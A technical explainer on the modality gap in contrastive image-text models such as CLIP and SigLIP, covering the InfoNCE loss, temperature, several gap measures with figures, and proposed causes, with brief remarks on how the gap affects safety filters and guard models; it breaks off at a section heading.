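# The modality gap in contrastive image-text embeddings and its effect on monitoring

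## How images and text come to share one space

The modality gap is the separation between the regions that images and text occupy in the vector space of a contrastive model. Such a model has one encoder for each kind of input, or modality, and learns to score matched pairs above mismatched ones. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP turns a photograph and a caption into separate lists of numbers that a program can compare directly. Several tools for overseeing AI systems rely on that comparison, so the gap can affect what they find or block.

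### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents an input. CLIP's embeddings have between 512 and 1,024 entries, depending on the version. A single entry rarely has a meaning that a person could name. The useful information lies in where an embedding sits relative to others, and the usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

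$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from -1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, which places them all on the surface of a sphere. The denominator in the cosine formula is then 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. For two such embeddings $u$ and $v$, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2(1-u\cdot v)$, so cosine and distance determine each other, and a higher cosine always means a shorter distance.

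In a high-dimensional space, unlike in three dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 512 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so a score of 0.3 would be far above chance if embeddings were random directions. Real embeddings are not random, so a raw score has no fixed meaning and can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same model.

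### CLIP's two encoders

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks that share no weights. The image encoder is either a convolutional network (a ResNet) or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder is a Transformer. Each ends in its own learned matrix, which maps the encoder's output to the shared number of dimensions. The two outputs are rescaled to length one and combined only when the similarity score is computed. This is convenient for search because an archive can embed each image once, store the vector and compare it with any later query.

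The training data consisted of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The team had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but the network learned slowly. Predicting only which caption belonged to which image was easier, and switching a simple baseline to this task made it four times as efficient at learning to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

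### The InfoNCE loss and its temperature

That matching task needs a loss, a number that training tries to make small. CLIP's is InfoNCE, a name that comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), where the task was to pick the one true sample out of a set of N. In a batch of N pairs, let $x_i$ be the embedding of image i and $y_i$ that of its caption. The loss from images to text is

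$$L_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$. A second loss, $L_{T\to I}$, compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and CLIP trains on the average of the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

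A batch of three pairs is enough to follow the arithmetic. The similarities below are invented.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog in a park" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the beach dog | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Photo of the park dog | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The temperature, τ, sets how sharply the loss depends on differences between scores. Suppose it is 0.07. Dividing the top row by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives weights in the proportion 1 to 0.65 to 0.08. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 0.58, and the row contributes -log 0.58, or 0.55, to the loss. The right caption for the bus photo gets a higher probability, 0.85, because both wrong captions score far below it. The loss of the batch, averaged over both directions, is about 0.39.

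At a temperature of 0.01, the same top row gives the right caption a probability of 0.95, and the batch loss drops to about 0.015. At a temperature of 1, the probability is 0.36, barely better than a random guess among three captions. Adding 0.5 to every score would change none of these figures, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. A matched pair scoring 0.30 can therefore have a low loss if the other scores in its row and column are sufficiently lower.

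Temperature also determines which mistakes affect training most. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives the gradients for models trained on images alone. The pull on the matched pair always equals the sum of the pushes on the mismatched ones, and the temperature determines how that total push is divided among them. For the beach photo, the park caption receives 54% of the push at a temperature of 1, about 90% at 0.07 and practically all of it at 0.01, which leaves almost none for the bus caption.

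Wang and Liu's models learned nothing useful with a loss that reproduced the limit of zero temperature, where only the nearest wrong match matters. At the opposite limit, where all wrong matches count alike, the models did much worse on later tasks than models trained in the ordinary way. Low temperatures above zero can also do harm, because the nearest wrong match often has a similar meaning, as with the two dogs, and pushing it away can damage the grouping by meaning that makes the embeddings useful.

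CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier on the model's scores at 100 to keep training stable, which sets a minimum temperature of 0.01. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) note in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that the temperature does fall to this minimum. CLIP therefore ends training at a temperature where near misses dominate.

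### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

A model that can match captions to images can also label images without being trained on that task, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one description for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and embeds them all with the text encoder. A new image gets the label of the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Radford and colleagues reported that their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 11.5% for an earlier zero-shot attempt. The original ResNet-50 had the same accuracy as their model, but it was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

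The wording of the descriptions matters because each class is represented only by a text embedding. A class name alone can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" can mean the machine or the bird. Putting the name into the template "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. The method was weak on more specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue and counting objects.

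Researchers usually compare zero-shot classifiers with linear probes. To train a probe, they freeze the model, collect labelled examples and fit a linear classifier to the model's embeddings or internal states. A zero-shot classifier is also linear and multiplies the image embedding by one set of weights per class, but its weights come from the text encoder. A probe on image embeddings learns its weights from labelled images, so it never has to compare images with text.

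On most of the 27 datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, zero-shot classification was 10 to 25 points less accurate than a probe trained on the full set of labels. With only four labelled examples per class, a probe on the same features did no better on average than zero-shot classification. The shortfall against the fully trained probe shows that the image embeddings hold information that comparing them with written class names fails to extract. It is not a measure of the modality gap, because the probe also benefited from many examples of the task.

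### Matched pairs in separate regions

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) passed matched image-caption pairs through trained models, plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and drew a line connecting each pair. The images formed one cluster and the captions another, with the lines running between them. *Mind the Gap*, the paper that reported this result, named the separation the modality gap. In such a space, the photograph of the beach dog would be in a different cluster from its caption.

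Beyond CLIP, Liang and colleagues found the same separation in VideoCLIP (video and text), ConVIRT (medical images and text) and CLASP (protein amino-acid sequences and text). Their main plots used UMAP, a non-linear method that can exaggerate clusters, but a linear projection also showed the separation. They traced it partly to the two encoders' random starting weights and partly to the contrastive loss. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) later measured a gap in an audio-text model, and they describe the gap's practical consequences as still under debate.

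The finding is surprising because the numerator of InfoNCE grows as a matched pair moves closer together. There was also a theorem that seemed to point the other way. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, studied what happens to the loss of an encoder f as the number of wrong matches grows without limit. Apart from a constant that depends on that number, the loss approaches

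$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x)\cdot f(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\exp\big(f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau\big)$$

where x and y are a matched pair and $x^-$ is a random other input. The term on the left is smallest when matched inputs receive identical vectors, a property Wang and Isola call alignment. The term on the right is smallest when the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere, which they call uniformity. If CLIP's embeddings had both properties, each caption would lie exactly on top of its image and no part of the sphere would belong to one modality.

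The theorem assumes a single encoder, though. In Wang and Isola's setting, one network embeds both x and y, which are typically two crops of the same picture. CLIP has two networks with separate weights. Mager and colleagues point out that these networks can learn equally good features without placing matched items in the same part of the sphere. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) also describes how trained models put the modalities in distinct areas, even though the loss pushes towards aligned and evenly spread embeddings.

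CLIP's good test results did little to reveal the modality gap. Zero-shot classification ranks descriptions against other descriptions for a given image, and the training task ranks captions against captions or images against images. Neither task requires a caption to outrank an image.

### What oversight tools take from the space

Some monitoring tasks do make that comparison, or depend on the scores in other ways. An investigator searching a mixed body of evidence, such as chat logs stored with screenshots, reads the items in order of their similarity to the query. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that in a shared index of this kind the gap can sort items by modality ahead of relevance. Researchers who want to explain an image model in words look up the captions or concepts nearest to an image embedding and use them to describe what the model has picked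 up. A safety filter blocks an image if its similarity to the written name of an unwanted concept exceeds a threshold. A guard model built on contrastive encoders uses the image and text vectors together as features to classify mixed inputs, such as a harmless-looking picture with a threatening caption, as safe or unsafe.

Guard models can also be built on a generative vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images through a vision encoder and answers in text. A contrastive model produces only embeddings, but its image encoder sometimes serves as the vision encoder of a generative model. For Flamingo, a generative model from 2022, Google DeepMind trained a pair of encoders in the style of CLIP, discarded the text encoder and connected the image encoder to an existing language model. A model built this way computes its answer through many layers that process image and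 text together, rather than from the cosine between two finished embeddings.

Image and text can still lie apart inside a generative model. *Through the LENS* (2026) divided the internal states of two generative models into small local clusters and counted a cluster as mixed if neither modality made up 80% or more of it. In LLaVA, 0% of clusters were mixed at layer 8 and 5.7% at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, 5.7% were mixed at layer 9, 0.7% at layer 18 and 1.5% at layer 27. Most clusters belonged largely to one modality at every layer reported, but the share of mixed clusters changed differently with depth in the two models. These counts describe states within a network, whereas the modality gap in CLIP is an offset between final embeddings, so a correction designed for CLIP's embeddings cannot simply be applied to a generative guard model.

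## Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the modality gap in at least six ways, and two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

### Distance between the two means

The gap vector is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. Its length is the most common measure of the gap:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,\qquad \text{gap}=\|\Delta\|$$

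Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For comparison, opposite points on a sphere of radius one are 2 apart. Some papers, including *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), report the squared distance instead, which would be 0.67 here.

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) lists several limitations of this distance. It ignores which caption belongs to which image. If the captions filled the same region as the images but were rotated so that each lay far from its own image, the two means could still coincide, giving a measured gap of zero. The distance also ignores how much of the sphere a model uses, so 0.5 is a large separation between two tight clusters but a modest one between two clouds that each cover half the sphere. Finally, a few entries with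 extreme values can dominate the result.

### Measures that use matched pairs

Averaging the distance between each image and its own caption accounts for pairing. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1.18 for CLIP on MS COCO, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That average corresponds to a cosine of $1-1.18^2/2$, or about 0.30.

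Whether 0.30 is low depends on how similar unrelated items are. Schrodi and colleagues therefore proposed the Relative Modality Gap (RMG), which compares the two:

$$\mathrm{RMG}=\frac{m}{w+m},\qquad m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(x_i,y_i),\qquad d(u,v)=\frac{1-\cos(u,v)}{2}$$

Here m is the average distance between matched pairs, and w is the average distance between different items of the same modality, taken over both modalities. RMG is 0 when every caption has the same embedding as its image. It is 0.5 when matched pairs are, on average, as far apart as different items of the same modality.

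In the final layers of CLIP's encoders, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. If those figures also hold in the shared space, w is about 0.255. With a matched cosine of 0.30, m is 0.35 and RMG is about 0.58. Because this is above 0.5, a photograph would typically be closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. Schrodi and colleagues reported RMG values between 0.45 and 0.60 on MS COCO for CLIP models trained on CommonPool, a family of web datasets of different sizes.

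RMG and the distance between means can give quite different estimates of how much the gap has changed. Among models trained on the smallest CommonPool dataset, one way of filtering the training data cut the distance between means by more than half, from 0.73 to 0.35, while RMG fell only from 0.53 to 0.45.

RMG cannot distinguish image and text embeddings that occupy separate regions from pairs that are poorly matched. Schrodi and colleagues drew 1,000 random image embeddings and 1,000 random text embeddings in eight dimensions and paired them up. The two sets were not separated, but RMG was 0.50 because the paired embeddings were unrelated. The measure also needs matched pairs, which an archive of unlabelled screenshots and chat logs may not have.

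### Adjusting for spread

RelGap, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in October 2026, needs no pairs. It divides the distance between the means by the typical distance of an embedding from the mean of its own modality:

$$\mathrm{RelGap}=\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}\|x_A-\mu_A\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|x_B-\mu_B\|^2\right)}}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the means of modalities A and B. For FLAVA, an image-text model, the distance between means on MS COCO was 0.81 and RelGap was 1.00. For CLAP, an audio-text model, RelGap ranged from 0.38 to 0.75 across three collections of sounds.

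The adjustment matters most when a method changes the scale of the whole space. Gupta and colleagues trained small layers, called adapters, on top of CLAP. One version converted each output into non-negative numbers that sum to one, which can pack all the embeddings much closer together. On the Clotho sound collection, the distance between means was 0.514 with an ordinary linear adapter and 0.007 with this version, a fall of 99%. RelGap fell by only about a third, from 0.689 to 0.468, so most of the apparent improvement was a change of scale.

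Two clouds of embeddings with a RelGap of 1 can be completely separate, even though two bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart overlap heavily. This is because the denominator of RelGap adds up the spread in every direction. A spread of 0.81 divided evenly among 512 directions is only about 0.04 in each, far less than a distance of 0.81 between the means. RelGap doesn't measure how much of the spread lies along the gap or whether matched pairs are close.

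Gupta and colleagues also reported the silhouette score. Each embedding's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to embeddings of its own modality and $b$ is its average distance to those of the other. The overall score is the average across all embeddings and ranges from -1 to 1. FLAVA scored 0.34 on MS COCO, while CLAP scored as low as 0.07 on one of the sound collections. In high-dimensional spaces, the score can be low even when the modalities are completely separated, because distances within a modality are already large.

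### Separability and the shape of the two clouds

A researcher can test directly whether image and text embeddings occupy distinct regions by fitting a flat boundary between them and counting how many fall on the correct side. This measures linear separability. A related measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen image scores higher than a randomly chosen text along a given direction. It is 0.5 for a direction that carries no information about modality and 1 for perfect separation.

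Sharma and Saxena tested five CLIP and SigLIP encoders on several datasets, for a total of 23 combinations. SigLIP is a family of contrastive models from Google that replaces InfoNCE with a loss computed separately for each image-text pair. The AUC for separating images from texts was 1.0 along the direction in which the combined embeddings vary most, and averaged 0.5 along random directions. However, the AUC can't be used to compare the size of the gap between models, because every model scored 1.0 and two sets of embeddings can be perfectly separable even when they are very close together.

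The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the lowest average cost of moving one cloud of points onto the other:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,c(x,y)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where c is the cost of moving a point from x to y and γ ranges over all the ways of assigning the points of P to those of Q. The distance can detect differences in shape that remain when the means coincide. But the calculation chooses the cheapest assignment, whether or not it puts images with their own captions. Captions that filled the same region as the images in a rotated arrangement could therefore have a Wasserstein distance of zero.

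In *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (2025), the Wasserstein-2 distance followed the same trend across models as the distance between means. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) uses another distance between distributions, the energy distance. In its usual form, this is twice the average distance between an image and a text, minus the average distance between two images and the average distance between two texts. It is zero only when the image and text distributions are identical.

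In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that the distance between means and linear separability both miss mismatches between image and caption embeddings that remain after a correction. They instead measure the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image, and compare the two sets of distances. After they shifted the embeddings so that the means coincided, the two sets of distances still differed substantially.

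### Figures for six encoders

Dhimoïla and colleagues also measured six encoders in the same way on three datasets. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and SigLIP2 is a successor to SigLIP trained on a mixture of objectives. LAION is a collection of image-text pairs from the web.

| Encoder | Distance between means, LAION | Distance between means, MS COCO | Distance between means, ImageNet | Wasserstein, LAION | Wasserstein, MS COCO |
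|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The value of 0.82 for the smaller CLIP model on MS COCO reproduces the original 2022 measurement. The two SigLIP models are newer, but they have larger gaps than any CLIP or OpenCLIP model on every measure. SigLIP still matches captions to MS COCO images as accurately as the larger OpenCLIP model.

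The figures also depend on the data. For the smaller OpenCLIP model, the distance between the image and text means is 0.51 on LAION, the source of its training data, and 0.77 on ImageNet. Measures can also disagree on the same data. On LAION, this model's means are much closer together than those of the smaller CLIP model, but its Wasserstein distance is slightly larger.

The Wasserstein distances and the distances between means in this table are not on the same scale. The Wasserstein distance is often the smaller of the two, which would be impossible if it were computed with ordinary Euclidean distance. The values are useful for comparing encoders within a column.

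### A roughly constant offset

Each of these measures gives a single number, so none shows how the separation varies from pair to pair. In the simplest case, the offset would be the same for every pair, and adding one fixed vector to each caption would move it onto its image. Zhang and colleagues tested how close CLIP comes to this by comparing the difference $g_i=x_i-y_i$ for each matched pair with the average difference, the gap vector $\Delta$.

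The cosine between a pair's own difference and the average difference was 0.70 on MS COCO. With the length of 1.18 from before, this is enough to split the difference into a part that all pairs share and a part that belongs to the pair:

$$g_i=\Delta+e_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|g_i\|^2=\|\Delta\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2$$

The shared part is about 0.70 × 1.18, or 0.83, long, which agrees with the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues found by subtracting the means. The squared length of the shared part is about 0.69, and that of the whole difference is 1.39, so this constant offset makes up about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption. The other half comes from a vector about 0.84 long that varies from pair to pair.

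The same calculation gives a constant share of about 45% for ConVIRT, the medical image-text model, and about 62% for VideoCLIP (video and text) and CLASP (protein sequences and text).

The differences between image and text embeddings align more closely with the gap vector when they are averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues grouped the MS COCO pairs by the objects in them and compared the mean image and mean text embeddings of each class. The differences between these means were 0.88 long and had a cosine of 0.94 with the gap vector. The shared part is still 0.83 long, but the part specific to a class is only about 0.3, because averaging largely cancels out the peculiarities of individual pairs. On ImageNet the class-level cosine was lower, at 0.83.

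The image-text differences that Zhang and colleagues measured are almost identical in length but vary in direction. A cosine of 0.70 means that a typical pair's difference points about 45 degrees away from the average. The gap is therefore not a constant vector, although *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) treats it as constant after reporting almost no variance across pairs.

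Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap is orthogonal to the variation within each modality, so moving along the gap vector turns an image-like embedding into a text-like one without changing what distinguishes one image from another. They computed the cosine between the gap vector and each embedding's deviation from the mean of its modality. For CLIP, the average was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The average is not very informative because deviations from a mean cancel out in any direction. The standard deviation is better evidence, since even random directions in 512 dimensions would give about 0.04.

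Zhang and colleagues also checked what remains of the mean embeddings after removing the part along the gap. The remaining entries averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on MS COCO. They treat this remainder as zero, but over 512 entries, a standard deviation of 0.02 amounts to a vector about 0.45 long. Images and captions therefore seem to share a sizeable offset from the centre of the sphere, in addition to the offset that separates them.

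Sharma and Saxena's results support the idea of one dominant direction. The difference between two means is always a single vector, and they found that this vector nearly coincides with the direction of greatest variation in the combined cloud, which accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the means. The vector also barely changed when they estimated it from different halves of the data. These percentages can be much higher than the half that the constant offset contributes to the distance between a matched pair, because they describe only the distance between the means.

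### What the constant vector leaves out

Schrodi and colleagues compared the mean of each embedding entry for images and for text. Most entries had nearly the same mean for both, but a few had very different means. Plotting two of these few entries against each other separated the modalities perfectly on both MS COCO and ImageNet.

This fits with a single dominant direction if most of the gap vector's length lies in a few entries. However, the separating entries varied a great deal within one modality and hardly at all within the other. This complicates the idea of a clean offset, because a fixed shift would change an entry's mean but not its spread. Dhimoïla and colleagues also found that the gap stayed wide after they removed these entries, so the entries don't contain all of the separation.

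The number of entries that contain the difference also depends partly on the arbitrary way a model stores its embeddings. Applying the same rotation to the outputs of both encoders could spread the difference over hundreds of entries without changing any cosine, so a search tool or filter that uses only cosines would give the same results.

Neighbour orderings do not have this problem, and they count more heavily against a constant vector. If every caption were its image minus the same vector, the distance between any two captions would equal the distance between their images:

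$$\|y_i-y_j\|=\|(x_i-\Delta)-(x_j-\Delta)\|=\|x_i-x_j\|$$

Each item would then have the same neighbours in the same order in both modalities. Schrodi and colleagues tested this with class averages. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using image embeddings and once using text embeddings. They compared the two rankings using the normalised Kendall distance, the share of neighbour pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders.

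Suppose the neighbours of "cat", in order, are dog, deer and truck among images, and dog, truck and deer among texts. The rankings disagree on one of the three pairs, deer and truck, so the distance is 0.33. Identical rankings score 0, reversed rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Three 100-class subsets of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
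| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Apart from CLIP on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the rankings agreed no better than chance. CLIP can still be accurate at zero-shot classification because that task only requires an image to be closest to the right description. The Kendall distance gives every pair of neighbours the same weight, and with 100 classes, most of the comparisons are between classes that have little to do with the one in question, such as whether a truck or a lamp is closer to a cat. A value near 0.5 rules out a pure shift, but the few nearest neighbours could still agree.

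Image and text embeddings also differ in the shape of their distributions. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier findings that CLIP's embeddings spread farther in some directions than in others and that common and rare concepts occupy different parts of the space. Sharma and Saxena subtracted each modality's mean from its embeddings, which removes the constant offset completely. The image and text distributions were still distinguishable in 21 of their 23 combinations.

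A single vector therefore predicts well where the mean caption of a class lies relative to the mean image. However, it accounts for only about half of the squared distance between a particular image and its caption, and it does not predict which captions are near a given caption.

### Angles that stay the same across models

The gap differs between models, and the neighbour orderings differ between modalities. However, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that the angles between images and texts are stable across separately trained models. The models' raw embeddings have no common coordinates, but the cosine between a given image and a given text in one model was close to the cosine between the same two items in another.

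They then looked for a direct conversion between models. Using only images, they fitted an orthogonal map, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and so preserves all lengths and angles. If the columns of $X$ and $\tilde X$ hold the embeddings of the same images in the two models, the map is

$$\hat Q=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|\tilde X-QX\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with subscript F denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Before fitting, they subtracted the mean of the embeddings in each model, and after applying the map they added back the mean of the target model.

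The tests paired OpenAI's CLIP with a LAION-trained CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA in turn. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs, the map raised the average cosine between the two models' embeddings of the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also brought the text embeddings into close agreement, although it was fitted only on images. Images from about 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the map, and a map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, which contains general objects. More flexible maps matched the images more closely but transferred poorly to text.

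Gupta, Kansal and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the agreement. The scores that minimise InfoNCE measure how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance:

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+C$$

Under certain assumptions about how each dataset was selected, two ideal models trained on different data would learn scores that differ only in the constant C. Real models only approximate these scores, because embeddings have a limited number of dimensions and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

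Models can have different gaps despite this result. An orthogonal map preserves length, so if it alone related two models exactly, their gap vectors would be equally long. On MS COCO, the gap vector has length 0.81 for the larger CLIP model and 1.04 for SigLIP, so converting between them requires shifting the means as well as rotating the embeddings. Leaving out the shift made little difference to which class an aligned embedding matched, but it lowered the cosines between individual embeddings. The evidence comes mainly from classification datasets, and Gupta, Kansal and colleagues did not establish that the agreement is close enough for fine-grained search.

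## Why contrastive training leaves a gap

If every pair matched perfectly and the encoders could place each item anywhere, CLIP's loss would be lowest with no gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proved this for two separate sets of embeddings in the limit of very large batches, where Wang and Isola had assumed a single encoder. Trained models do not reach this arrangement, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the random starting weights, while others blame the low temperature, the captions or the path that gradient descent takes. Researchers have tested most of these explanations by removing the suspected cause and checking whether the gap disappears.

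### Narrow cones at initialisation

An untrained encoder already places its outputs close together. Liang and colleagues passed 5,000 MS COCO images and captions through networks with random weights and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs from the same network. The average was 0.99 for a ResNet, 0.72 for an image transformer and 0.67 for a text transformer, whereas random directions would average about zero. This is called the cone effect because the outputs fill only a narrow cone of the embedding space. The image transformer's average rose to 0.94 when the inputs were pure noise, so the effect does not depend on meaningful inputs.

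The non-linear steps in a network do most of the narrowing. Stacks of purely linear layers showed little cone effect, but two layers with a sigmoid function brought the average cosine to 0.99. Liang and colleagues also proved a theorem about layers that use ReLU, the function φ that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let W be a matrix of random weights and b a vector of random biases, all normally distributed with variance $1/d_{\text{out}}$, where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. For two inputs u and v whose lengths have the ratio r,

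$$\cos(u,v)<\frac{2}{r+1/r}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\cos\big(\phi(Wu+b),\,\phi(Wv+b)\big)>\cos(u,v)$$

with probability at least $1-O(1/d_{\text{out}})$. If the inputs have equal lengths, the condition excludes only inputs that already point the same way.

The narrowing happens because the layer adds the same bias to both inputs, turning them towards a common direction, and because ReLU removes the negative entries that could make two outputs point in opposite directions. In a very wide network of this kind, two perpendicular inputs of length one have a cosine of about 0.61 after one layer, 0.83 after two and 0.92 after three.

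The direction of the cone depends on the random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times and gave every copy the same data, each copy's outputs formed a separate cluster. Eleven ResNets that differed only in their random seeds still had separate cones after full training on ImageNet. CLIP has two encoders with different starting weights, so it has a gap before training begins.

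To test whether this initial gap determines the final one, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of CLIP from scratch on MS COCO, with batches of 64 and a temperature of 0.01. The first version had ordinary random weights and an initial gap of 1.19. For the second, they fitted an orthogonal matrix that moved the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. After training, the gap was 1.30 in the first version and 0.75 in the second.

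The random starting weights cannot be the only cause, since the second model developed nearly all of its gap during training. They seem to contribute, though, because removing the initial gap made the final gap 43% smaller. Both runs used a temperature of 0.01, whereas CLIP starts at 0.07, so the loss may have separated the modalities more strongly early in training than it does in CLIP.

### Repulsion at low temperature

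Liang and colleagues also examined how the loss of a fully trained CLIP changes with the size of its gap. They moved the image and text embeddings towards each other along the gap vector and rescaled them to length one after each shift. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. It dipped again after the two sets of embeddings had passed through each other. As they raised the temperature, this pattern gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

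The minimum at 0.82 is weak evidence on its own. CLIP's training had already lowered this loss at this temperature, so a shift in almost any direction would probably have raised it. The effect of temperature is more informative, and fine-tuning experiments confirmed that effect. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1. The gap was smaller at each higher temperature, and at 0.1 and 1 it shrank greatly or closed. Mager and colleagues later found a gap of 0.88 after fine-tuning with a learned temperature that started at 0.01, but only 0.02 when they raised the temperature to 0.70 during training.

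A small simulation shows how a low temperature can favour a gap. Liang and colleagues placed six images on the equator of an ordinary sphere, 15 degrees apart, and moved the six captions together towards or away from the equator. Two pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other pair's caption than to its own. At a low temperature, the loss was lower with the captions away from the equator than on it. Without the mismatch, this effect disappeared.

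The InfoNCE formula gives the following average losses if the mismatch consists of two neighbouring captions that have swapped places:

| Pairs and temperature | Captions on the equator | Captions 60 degrees away |
|---|---|---|
| Two captions swapped, 0.01 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Two captions swapped, 1 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| No captions swapped, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

When the captions lie on the equator, one of the affected images has a cosine of 1 with the wrong caption and 0.966 with the right one. At a temperature of 0.01, this difference of 0.034 adds about 3.4 to the loss for that image. Moving the captions 60 degrees away from the equator halves every cosine, and therefore halves the added loss. It also halves the margin for the correctly matched images, but this raises their loss by less than it lowers the loss for the mismatched images.

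Mager and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off. Let $a_{ij}$ be the cosine between image i and caption j. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss for image i is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

This is zero if the right caption has the highest score. If it doesn't, and the encoders cannot correct the ranking, training can still reduce the loss by bringing all the scores closer to their average. An image then has nearly the same cosine with every caption, as happens when the captions form a tight cluster some distance from the image.

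A constant gap has exactly the same effect on the loss as a higher temperature. Suppose that every image has the value a along one direction and every caption has the value -a, which puts the modalities 2a apart. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of the remaining parts of the embeddings, then

$$x_i\cdot y_j=-a^2+(1-a^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j$$

The term $-a^2$ has no effect, because InfoNCE depends only on differences between scores. The factor $1-a^2$ shrinks all the differences, just as raising the temperature from τ to $\tau/(1-a^2)$ would. With CLIP's gap of 0.82, the factor is 0.83, so a temperature of 0.01 acts like one of 0.012. A gap of this size changes the loss only slightly, so removing it would do little to improve the loss.

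### Captions that leave things out

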